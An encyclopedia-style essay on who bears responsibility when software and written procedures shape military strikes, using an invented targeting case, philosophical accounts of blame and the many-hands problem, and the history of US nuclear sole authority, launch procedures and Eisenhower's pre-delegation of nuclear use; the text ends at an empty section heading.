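# Human Responsibility in Automated Military and Nuclear Decision Procedures

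## What responsibility means when people and machines share a decision

Human responsibility in automated military decisions concerns who answers for a use of force when written rules and software have fixed part of the decision before any official acts. The question is older than artificial intelligence. Nuclear planners faced it during the Cold War because they had to write orders before anyone knew what kind of attack would come. Crews of air-defence ships and batteries faced it when computers began to sort radar contacts for them, and it has returned with software that recommends targets. Philosophers, lawyers and military investigators use the word "responsible" in these cases, but they often mean different things by it.

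### One strike, five hands

An invented example illustrates most of the vocabulary. In March, a staff officer at headquarters writes a rule for attacking enemy supply trucks. A vehicle counts as one if it has stopped at a listed depot twice within three days and travels at night. An officer ranked major or above may approve a strike on it, and once that officer approves, the nearest aircraft attacks within the hour.

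An analyst keeps a list of enemy depots. In April the enemy abandons one, and a baker moves into the building. The analyst reads the report but forgets to take the address off the list. One night the software, which compares the list with drone video and phone locations, ranks the baker's van first, with a score of 91 out of 100. The collateral damage estimate (the civilian harm a strike is expected to cause) is zero. The major on duty has thirty more entries waiting. She reads the two numbers and approves the strike in forty seconds. A crew of two releases a bomb on the coordinates they receive, and it kills the baker and his two sons.

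The sequence from intelligence through selection, review and approval to the strike is a targeting chain, often called the kill chain. The software in it is a decision-support system, which gathers data, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally decides. The major is the human in the loop, the person who must act before the system's output takes effect. The staff officer's rule is a procedure, which here means an instruction that settles in advance what counts as a fact (this is a supply truck), who may act (a major) and what follows (an attack within the hour).

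Nobody in the chain wished the baker any harm, and only the analyst failed to do what the job required.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and an archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses his list to sort cases involving computers. Four senses matter for military procedures.

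Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if what they did helped bring it about. Without the staff officer, the analyst, the major or the crew, the van would have got home. The same is true of the software and the drone's battery, so causation alone is little help in judging anyone's conduct.

Role-responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The general who commands the air campaign was asleep and had never heard of the van, but he answers for the strike because he holds that command.

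Blameworthiness is the moral sense of responsibility. Calling the analyst blameworthy means that he did wrong and that others may fairly reproach him for it.

Legal liability, last, is exposure to punishment or to a bill for damages. It usually requires fault, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg broke into parts: the act caused the harm, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm that occurred was of the sort that the fault made likely. (Hart also had a fifth idea, the capacity to understand norms and govern one's conduct by them. It works below as a background assumption about everyone in the chain except the software.)

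A person can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. The crew directly caused the deaths, but few people would blame them on these facts. If the bomb had failed to explode, the analyst would have been just as careless but would have caused no death. A court could make the software company pay under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, even if everybody agreed that its engineers had behaved well. A leader can "take responsibility" in a speech, meaning the responsibility that comes with his role, without being held responsible in any other sense. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, noticed that when computers are involved, the person at fault is typically a programmer or designer, while the person whose act causes the harm is typically a user.

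One person does not have to bear all the consequences of a shared decision. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), an article from the United States Naval Academy, proposes dividing them, so that a manufacturer might owe compensation, a commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might face criminal charges. The legal doctrine of command responsibility also makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she failed to prevent or punish.

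### What blame requires

Philosophers disagree about much of moral responsibility, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most analyses share three conditions. The person had some control over the outcome, knew or could have known the act's possible consequences, and was free to do otherwise.

Knowledge has proved the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a blameworthy person plausibly must be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and her alternatives. The major knows that she is approving a strike, that killing civilians is wrong, and that she may refuse, but she does not know that the target is a baker. She is therefore unaware of her act under the description that matters, which seems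 to excuse her.

Ignorance excuses the major only if it is not her own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. If the major had skipped the briefing on how often the depot list goes out of date, most philosophers would say that her ignorance excuses her less, or not at all. But we then have to ask whether she was to blame for skipping it, and whether she knew what she was risking. Michael Zimmerman and others ask the same questions about each earlier act, and conclude that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance traces back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong. Such moments may be rare. If Zimmerman is right, honest people following a routine procedure can kill a family without anyone being to blame, even when no computer is involved.

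His opponents find this too lenient. The analyst had read the report but was not thinking of it at the moment that counted, so on the strict view he lacked the relevant awareness. Critics reply that most people blame a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food. On their view, the analyst's dormant knowledge is enough to make him responsible. This seems the better account of how armed forces, or any employer, treat a person whose job is to remember. The dispute matters in practice because errors in a procedure are much more often lapses of attention than choices.

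Dividing the work makes every one of the conditions harder to meet, because each participant knows only part of what is happening. The staff officer knows the rule but doesn't know about the van, the analyst knows the building but not what an entry on his list will set off, and the crew know only a pair of coordinates. The major sees the most, but only as a score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a civilian parallel from American courts, where judges used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret.

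A user in this position is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Some writers, including the encyclopedia's, also use the term for distrusting a machine too much, but the narrower meaning is more useful here. Distrust has its own dangers. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. One operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety.

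Control also weakens. The crew can say that another crew would have flown, and the major can say that her relief would have approved the same entry an hour later. The major has an alternative, since she has the authority to refuse, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to refuse this entry rather than the next one. Research on public administration describes the same shift in offices that grant loans and assess taxes. Once software applies the rules, discretion passes from the official at the counter to the managers and programmers who turned the policy into code.

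### Many hands, and the gap

The political theorist Dennis F. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. In his later book chapter *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he defines it as the problem that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does. He rejects both blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation as a whole, which would make every member equally guilty or equally excused, whatever he or she did.

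Thompson himself thinks individuals are to blame more often than they admit, and *Designing Responsibility* (2017) argues against three of their excuses. The first is "someone else would have done it". If that excuses the major, it also excuses her relief and every officer after that, which leaves nobody responsible for an act that somebody performed. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce the result. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the range of options, but they could still choose within it (the major could have asked for another pass of the drone). Ignorance fails as an excuse when the official should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if nobody could have predicted the particular one. Whoever ran the targeting office, for example, should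 have known that a list of addresses goes out of date, even without foreseeing the baker's case.

He also advises describing the outcome narrowly enough to identify who was responsible. The question of who killed the baker involves the whole chain, so he would ask instead who let an address stay on the list for weeks after the enemy had left.

This assigns a good deal of blame to individuals but, as Thompson grants, less than the harm seems to call for. In the invented case, the individual faults amount to one lapse of memory and perhaps one hasty approval, against three deaths. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors use this gap to define the problem of many hands more strictly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they reserve the term for situations in which one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible but none of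 its members. That is close to what other philosophers call a responsibility void, a group outcome for which no member is responsible, whether or not a machine is involved. Thompson, by contrast, thinks an individual culprit may well exist but be hard to find.

Diffusion of responsibility, which is often confused with the related problem of many hands, occurs when a decision is spread over so many people or steps that each person feels, or is, less answerable for it. People can feel less answerable than they are. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson observes that people in large organisations who bear some responsibility for a harm are less likely to see that they do, and that others are less likely to hold them to it. The analyst may feel untroubled because four other stages stood between his list and the bomb, but he is no less at fault.

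The responsibility gap has a different origin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control or intervene in what a computer does, the less they can reasonably be held responsible for it. He had in mind machines that learn, whose makers do not fully determine their behavior in advance. Robert Sparrow's 2007 paper "Killer Robots" applied this concern to autonomous weapons. Sparrow argued that the machine cannot be held responsible either, since it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer. The Naval Academy article describes the case that troubles these writers, in which every designer and commander has taken reasonable care, but the weapon encounters a situation nobody foresaw and attacks people it should have spared. Blame seems appropriate, but no person meets the conditions for it.

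Each problem can occur without the other. If a clerk with a card index replaced the software in the invented strike, the problem of many hands would be just as bad. If one engineer, working alone, built a learning weapon, tested it carefully and sent it out, there might still be a responsibility gap. Some philosophers doubt that there would be one. Deborah Johnson, for example, argues that a computer does nothing without the people who design, install and use it, and that treating it as an independent agent draws attention away from them.

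### When the machine only advises

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon: one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once somebody has activated it. A decision-support system does not go that far. Many are decades old and quite simple, such as a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and even experts may struggle to trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human decisions, when it sometimes weakens them.

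In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) argues that responsibility for a joint decision, even one in which a person approves the strike, may in some instances be harder to apportion than responsibility for a human's decision to deploy a fully autonomous weapon. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has made one visible choice, to let a machine select targets, and investigators can ask whether that choice was reasonable. In the baker's case, humans supplied the software's input, and its output then informed a human decision. A wrong detection becomes a wrong judgment of military value, and then a wrong allocation of aircraft. If the people at each stage could not have spotted the error, the major at the end could hardly have done so either. She can point to the score, while the engineers can reply that she was there to catch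 its mistakes.

Armed forces commonly say that responsibility always rests with the commander. This is correct as a statement about roles, and useful because it means somebody has to explain what happened, but it does not show that the commander had the knowledge or time that blame requires. Holland Michel concludes that a human in the loop does not assure accountability. He also mentions the opposite failure, in which people take the blame for a technical fault they had little chance of handling, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. How much the major is to blame for her approval depends on what she could have checked in forty seconds, which other people decided before her shift began.

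A procedure therefore shifts part of the responsibility back in time to the people who wrote it, who decide how a case will go but rarely see the people it affects. Thompson wants investigators to ask who designed a flawed process, and who knew of the flaw and could have fixed it but didn't. He concedes that this search may again turn up many contributors, some of them long retired. His remedy is to name specific people in advance to oversee the process and change it. He notes that this adds still more contributors, though their duties are more precisely defined. The staff officer who wrote the rule in March could not have known about the baker, but he could have required a date beside every address on the list and named someone to remove the old ones.

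## The United States nuclear launch procedure

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule known as sole authority. The rule did not exist in July 1945, when the Army issued the order under which its airmen bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A general drafted that order, and the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved it. President Harry Truman later wrote that the decision had been his.

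### The order of July 1945

*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the order to use the atomic bomb through the cables. On 22 July 1945 George Marshall, the chief of staff, told his deputy, Thomas Handy, to prepare a directive. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of building the bomb, wrote the text. It ordered a specially trained bomber group to drop the "first special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed visual bombing after about 3 August. The group would drop more bombs on the same cities as soon as they were ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, accepted the draft without changes, and on 25 July Handy sent it to Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Strategic Air Forces. The directive cited only Stimson's and Marshall's authority.

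In his memoir, Truman claimed "the final decision of where and when to use the atomic bomb" for himself, but on the next page he conceded that Spaatz had some latitude over the day and the target. Truman had also taken no part in selecting the four target cities. On 31 July, Stimson wrote to him that the bomb might fall as early as 1 August, slightly before the date in the order, and that Stimson had learned this only the day before. In 1962, Groves described the president's role as "one of noninterference" and thought that Truman's decision, if he made one, was to leave the existing plans alone.

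Truman did not have to order the bombing, but he knew it was coming. Stimson and Groves had briefed him in April with a memorandum that treated an attack on Japan as settled, and Knight-Boyle acknowledges that he may have approved it in broad terms. He could also have stopped it, as he stopped the next one. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back by hand that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That day Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace.

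Until then, the bombing would go ahead unless Truman stopped it, but afterwards it required his approval. He was therefore responsible for Hiroshima as a superior who could have halted other people's plan and let it proceed. That responsibility is serious, but it is different from the kind he claimed.

### How the president got sole authority

Marshall's note covered one bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the whole stockpile from the Army to a civilian commission, whose five members the president appointed. Truman later announced that by law only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. In fact, the Act let him direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, but it did not require his approval each time they used one. Custody mattered because early bombs had no locks, and anybody who held one could set it off. When James Forrestal, the defense secretary, pressed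 for military custody during the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman replied that he did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop one.

On 16 September 1948, the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the "Chief Executive" "when he considers such decision to be required". Later administrations kept the rule, and in November 2024 the Department of Defense told Congress that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment." Presidents have also refused to let allies limit this authority. In 1950, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation, but received only a statement that President Truman desired to keep him informed.

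No statute sets out the whole launch procedure, which rests mostly on policy and on the president's constitutional position as commander-in-chief. In 1962, John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that "History had given him this power."

The argument for sole authority has also changed. Truman wanted to restrain overzealous generals. Once the Soviet Union could attack within minutes, officials defended the rule because one person can decide quickly. For some years presidents even shared the power through pre-delegation, which authorized subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Today's procedure dates largely from the later concern with speed.

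### From the warning to the keys

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who once worked for the National Security Council, distinguishes occasions when the military wakes up the president from occasions when the president wakes up the military. The first kind begins with a warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to the North American air-defence command in Colorado, US Strategic Command in Omaha, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams then report how confident they are that an attack is under way. They can end the process by concluding that the alarm is false, but they have no say in the response to an alarm they believe. Radars can add a second, independent reading about ten minutes after launch. The president may decide before that reading arrives,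 because US policy allows launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the missiles land.

If the president makes the first call, the officers who answer have no sensor report that explains it, so they have to find out what is going on, and they have time to do it.

Officials first discuss a threat on an emergency call. If the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the call becomes a formal decision conference, which a senior officer at the Pentagon command center runs. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others may advise against an attack, but none of them can veto it. The president may also proceed without any adviser who cannot be reached.

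The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. These are in the Black Book, which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase known as the football. The book was once a heavy set of war plans, but planners shortened it after Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it in a hurry. A later aide compared the shorter version to a diner's breakfast menu. Lawyers have already reviewed every option for compliance with the law of armed conflict, but they did so in peacetime, for circumstances they had to imagine. The president may reject all the options or ask for a new one, and planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, with a shortened legal review. Experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose after a warning.

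To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card called the biscuit. The code only confirms the speaker's identity and does not itself launch any weapons. The officer who checks it can reject a wrong code, but a correct code is not evidence that the president is sober, well informed or acting lawfully.

The command center then converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, which carries it in code to the crews who execute it. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the number of the strike plan, the time of launch, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Officers could send it within a minute of hearing the order. Until then, these officers and the head of Strategic Command know both what the sensors have detected and what the president has said, so they can judge whether the order is lawful. If it is plainly unlawful,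 they have a duty not to pass it on.

To authenticate a launch order, the crew takes a sealed card from a safe and compares its codes with those in the message. The crew launches only if the codes match. A match shows that the order is authentic, but not why the president gave it or whether anyone has attacked the United States. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that service members presume an order to be legal when it reaches them through the chain of command. Knight-Boyle concludes that officers in an underground bunker would have no basis for deciding otherwise.

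Launching still takes several people. On a submarine it reportedly takes four, including the captain, and about fifteen minutes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty missiles. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys at the same time under the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together before a critical step can be taken. Each crew's completed turn counts as one launch vote, and two votes from the five crews are enough to launch. The missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can recall them.

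Under the voting rule, a single crew can neither start a war on its own nor stop one by refusing to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would still go if six of the ten officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Four officers in four different crews could prevent the launch, since only one complete crew would remain. Suppose, hypothetically, that each crew has an even chance of turning its keys and decides independently. At least two of the five crews would then vote to launch in 26 cases out of 32, or about 81% of the time. A launch officer can truthfully say that other crews would probably have fired the missile, because engineers designed the system that way. Thompson's objection to this excuse still applies, since all ten officers could give the same excuse.

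### Who could refuse

Under Air Force doctrine from May 2015, a nuclear order goes from the president, via the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to the combatant commanders, without passing through the defense secretary. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2017) cites this doctrine in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* as evidence against the belief that the secretary could block an order, a possibility he had earlier taken seriously. William Perry, a former defense secretary, confirmed to him that the secretary is outside the nuclear chain and that an objection would have no legal or practical force. The belief that the secretary could block an order by declining to pass it on comes largely from a 1974 Pentagon directive, in which the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary and then through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders in the field.

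Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who studied command systems, told Wellerstein that the question was a red herring. He read the 1974 directive mainly as an attempt to make the services invest in communications that could survive an attack. The Pentagon cancelled the directive in 2014, and its later versions appear to be secret, so a rule giving the secretary a veto could still exist, but the public evidence is clearly against one. Two officials have tried to create an informal veto through requests that officers did not have to follow. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, told officers to come to him or to Henry Kissinger if Richard Nixon gave them a launch order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if Donald Trump gave one.

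People who have worked in the system put more trust in the senior officers. C. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked at once whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If they weren't, he would have told the president that he needed more information, which is a way of refusing without saying no. He could not imagine officers replying "You got it, boss" to an illegal order, though he granted it was possible in theory. Feaver adds that the president needs many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process.

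Wellerstein has less faith that officers would refuse an order. He too expects them to find some way around a president who is obviously raving, but he worries about an impulsive or ill-advised order that arrives correctly formatted on a secure channel. The 2015 doctrine defines the use of nuclear weapons as "a political decision and not a military one", which discourages officers from objecting that an order is a bad idea. Wellerstein writes that counting on refusal is "just hoping things will break in a way that would be convenient." Perry thought the chairman might try to disobey and could face a court martial for it.

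The disagreement is narrower than it looks because the insiders' confidence is mostly about peacetime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, does not much fear a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees little protection against one who is "erratic in a war". War also makes a strike easier to justify. Weaver gives the example of an attack that kills 7 million Russian civilians and saves 170 million Americans, which he considers proportionate if someone can show it would have that effect. The officers who would have to accept such a claim are not lawyers, and they would have only minutes to decide. Military law obliges them to refuse an unlawful order but punishes them for refusing a lawful one. An officer could reasonably ask for more information, but I doubt many would refuse outright.

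Several proposals would give someone other than the president a formal right to object. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would have the defense secretary certify that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. Bills introduced in 2025 would require congressional approval, or certification by the defense secretary, for a nuclear first strike. Knight-Boyle sees problems with all of these proposals. Someone would have to decide whether an attack was under way, an unelected official would gain a veto over an elected president, and that official might be dead or unreachable when needed. She reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist.

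### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Air Force Major Harold Hering was training to become a missile launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He asked his instructors, in essence, how he could know from inside a Minuteman bunker that a launch order from the president was legal, considered and sane. Their answers did not satisfy him, and he kept asking. The Air Force disqualified him from the work and forced him out. More than forty years later, Wellerstein tracked him down and read his journal, in which Hering describes hearing of his disqualification in front of his family.

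A launch officer can establish that the message came from the command center, and the command center can establish that the order came from the president. Nobody in the sequence certifies the president's state of mind, so the officer cannot know it. The Defense Department checks the people who handle the weapons through medical evaluations and continuous monitoring, but Wellerstein has found no equivalent for the president.

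The Air Force wanted launch officers who would fire without an answer to Hering's question. If crews had to be persuaded first, an enemy might hope that they would hesitate, which would somewhat weaken the threat of retaliation. A crew in a bunker also could not form a sound opinion about the order. But Hering had not refused an order. He asked whether anybody had checked it, and the Air Force treated the question as evidence that he was unreliable.

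### Compliance as a number

Strategic Command has since defined reliable crews in writing, in its instruction SI 526-01 of June 2020, which sets out how the armed services should test nuclear weapons and report the results. The command released part of the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act, but most of it remains classified, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United States Strategic Command Instruction SI 526-01* (2025). The Air Force's rules for testing land-based missiles, in Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023), follow the instruction. One stated purpose of the tests is to give the head of Strategic Command figures for accuracy and reliability.

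According to a passage quoted in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), the reliability of "command and control procedures" (CCP) is the likelihood that a valid Emergency Action Message reaches the crews and that they then "perform all necessary actions" to commit the weapon. The services must estimate and report it every year. Where feasible, a test flight begins with an exercise message. Twice a year, the Air Force also runs simulated launches in which crews go through the whole procedure, including the key turn, without firing a missile.

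Planners use a different quantity, damage expectancy, to judge how well a strike would work. It is the probability of achieving the desired damage to a target:

DE = PA × PD

PA = PLS × WSR × PTP × (1 − PCLIP)

The values below are invented, since the real ones are secret.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| PLS | Prelaunch survivability, in planners' usual vocabulary: the chance that the weapon survives until its launch | 0.95 |
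| WSR | Weapon system reliability: the chance that the warhead detonates where it should, leaving enemy action aside | 0.90 |
| PTP | Probability to penetrate: the chance of getting through enemy defences | 0.98 |
| PCLIP | Probability of clipping terrain: by Hayes's inference, the chance that the ground obstructs the flight path | 0.01 |
| PA | Probability of arrival: the product of PLS, WSR, PTP and (1 − PCLIP) | 0.83 |
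| PD | Probability of damage, which depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, and on the target's hardness, size and distance from the aim point | 0.85 |
| DE | Damage expectancy: PA times PD | 0.71 |

The services report CCP to reveal deficiencies and trends, but neither equation includes it. If each of the five crews in the earlier example has an even chance of turning its keys, and every message gets through, the missile receives the two votes it needs about 81% of the time. Multiplying the damage expectancy by 0.81 would lower it from 0.71 to about 0.57. The official calculation would still give 0.71 even if every crew refused.

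Hayes fears that such figures give commanders, and above all the president, false confidence that a strike will go as planned. He also cites a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter that suggests a reason for leaving CCP out. Carter held that communications under nuclear attack would fail and recover from one minute to the next, so any single probability would rest on too many assumptions to mean much. If he was right, including CCP would make the result look more complete without making it more accurate. Damage expectancy is better read as a conditional figure, the chance of success once a crew has received and obeyed the order. It is unclear whether anyone would explain this to a president with ten minutes to decide.

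Hayes does not discuss refusal, but under the definition of CCP, a crew that receives a valid message and does not turn its keys has not performed all the necessary actions. It therefore lowers CCP as much as a crew that misreads a code or runs out of time. "Valid" here can only mean authentic and properly transmitted, since a crew cannot test anything else. An officer who correctly recognised an unlawful order and refused it, as military law requires, would therefore count as a failure of the system.

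Counting refusals as failures in a test statistic does not make refusal an offence. The practice has some justification, because a crew that knows only the codes would be guessing about the law, and a planner who wants to know whether the missiles will launch has no reason to separate good guesses from bad ones. The exercises also cannot measure willingness to refuse, since no officer has a moral objection to a simulated launch. But an organisation that tracks a failure rate will normally try to reduce it, and it can do so by replacing officers who have doubts as well as faulty radios.

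The measure also leaves out the officers at the command center, whose refusal would be best informed because they could have judged whether the order was lawful. In SI 526-01, the CCP timeline runs from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, so it starts only after those officers have sent the message.

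## Nuclear orders written before the event

Planners wrote the options in the president's Black Book as responses to attacks they could only imagine. During the Cold War, American, British and Soviet leaders also prepared for the possibility of their own deaths.

### How an imagined situation becomes an instruction

Suppose an engineer leaves a note for the keeper of a dam. It says that if the water passes the red mark, and the gauge at the upstream bridge also reads high, the keeper must open the north gate as wide as he thinks necessary. The note has four parts. Water above the mark is the trigger. The upstream reading is a test of whether the trigger has really been met, since a floating branch can jam the gauge at the dam. Opening the north gate is the prescribed response, and how wide to open it is left to the keeper's discretion.

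The engineer wrote the note in a dry August and could not have known that a family would be camping below the north gate on a wet night in March. The keeper can see their lantern, but the engineer chose the north gate over the south one, and he may not know why. If he opens it and the family drowns, he will have known they were there, but he will have been carrying out a decision she made without knowing that.

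The writer of an order can leave more of the decision to the executor by making the trigger vague or allowing wide discretion. If she sets a precise trigger and a fixed response, she keeps the decision herself, but the order will be wrong whenever circumstances differ from what she imagined. A limit on civilian deaths that a headquarters sets before anyone has picked a target is also an instruction written in advance.

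### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

President Dwight Eisenhower had to plan for a surprise attack that destroyed Washington before anyone there could give an order. He also had to prevent officers from starting a nuclear war by mistake. He faced the always/never dilemma, in which nuclear weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the term to Peter Feaver.

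Eisenhower gave some commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called pre-delegation. In April 1956 he authorised air-defence forces to use them against attacking aircraft. On 22 May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, and officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions for particular commanders. These included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which had the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

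The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a partly declassified text that may be a draft, states the general condition that a commander could use nuclear weapons when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President" or by whoever was acting in his place. The authority lapsed as soon as either could be reached.

Officials had trouble defining the "attack" that would trigger the orders. According to Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, a February 1957 draft excluded minor attacks and attacks on minor forces, and limited the weapons to the size and number necessary. The next year's draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the security of the United States or to its major forces. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay, the executive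 secretary of the National Security Council, found weak points in that draft. One of its examples of an attack was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern war, it might belong to somebody else.

Burr concludes that the commander in Europe would have had authority to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany in a conventional attack with tanks and infantry.

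Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that an attack on the United States itself had happened. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* set a weaker test. The Atlantic commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and then try them all. Only after establishing that communications were impossible could he "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States." Several pages around this passage remain secret and may contain further checks, but a commander who relied on the loss of communications would have inferred the attack without knowing that it had happened.

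McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, set out the planned responses for President Lyndon Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). That March, Johnson had approved updated instructions that differed little from Eisenhower's.

| Emergency | Duty to reach the president first | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
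| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None, on the same condition | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack that has struck the US | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy traced the difference between the defensive cases and the others to Eisenhower's view that a nuclear explosion hitting only military forces was a "very much less serious matter". The 1958 draft had allowed commanders to hit attacking forces inside Soviet territory, which, as Lay noted, could amount to retaliation once the weapons had a long enough range. The ban on striking the Soviet Union in the last case seems to have settled this problem.

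Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and revised others so that nobody could read them as a licence. In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, then the deputy defense secretary, to brief the commanders until all were "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit". The mention of spirit suggests that Eisenhower knew how much the wording left to the commanders' judgment. A commander would have had to decide whether an assault was major, whether he had time to keep calling Washington, and whether his command would survive if he waited.

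Some commanders had their own views on when to use pre-delegated nuclear authority. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers quote General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command, who told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Nothing in the declassified instructions permits that. Yet a commander with pre-delegated authority must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, because the authority is meant for times when nobody above him can help. Feaver and Geers point out that he could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him.

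Officials kept the advance authorizations in place despite recognizing their danger. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Bundy warned John F. Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a large Russian action might start a nuclear war "on his own initiative if he could not reach you." Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but fourteen months later he recommended the updated instructions to Johnson.

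The public knew none of this. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent, spoke about pre-delegation during the 1964 campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised a corrective statement, but the National Security Archive found that Johnson never made one, so voters could not hold the person who set the policy to account for it. By 1968, a plan called Furtherance also called for commanders to make a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers asked him to let the commanders choose between the two countries. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of this authority in 1976, although Bruce Blair's research indicated that pre-delegation lasted into the late 1980s. It is not publicly known whether any remains.

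Feaver and Geers observe in the policy's favour that the advance instruction takes the place of the order the president would have given, so the commander acts lawfully and the president keeps formal control. This is a good answer to the question of who had authority. The decision itself would have been divided between Eisenhower, who chose the kinds of case the instruction covered, and the commander, who would have had to decide whether he was in one.

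### SIOP-62 and the president's choices

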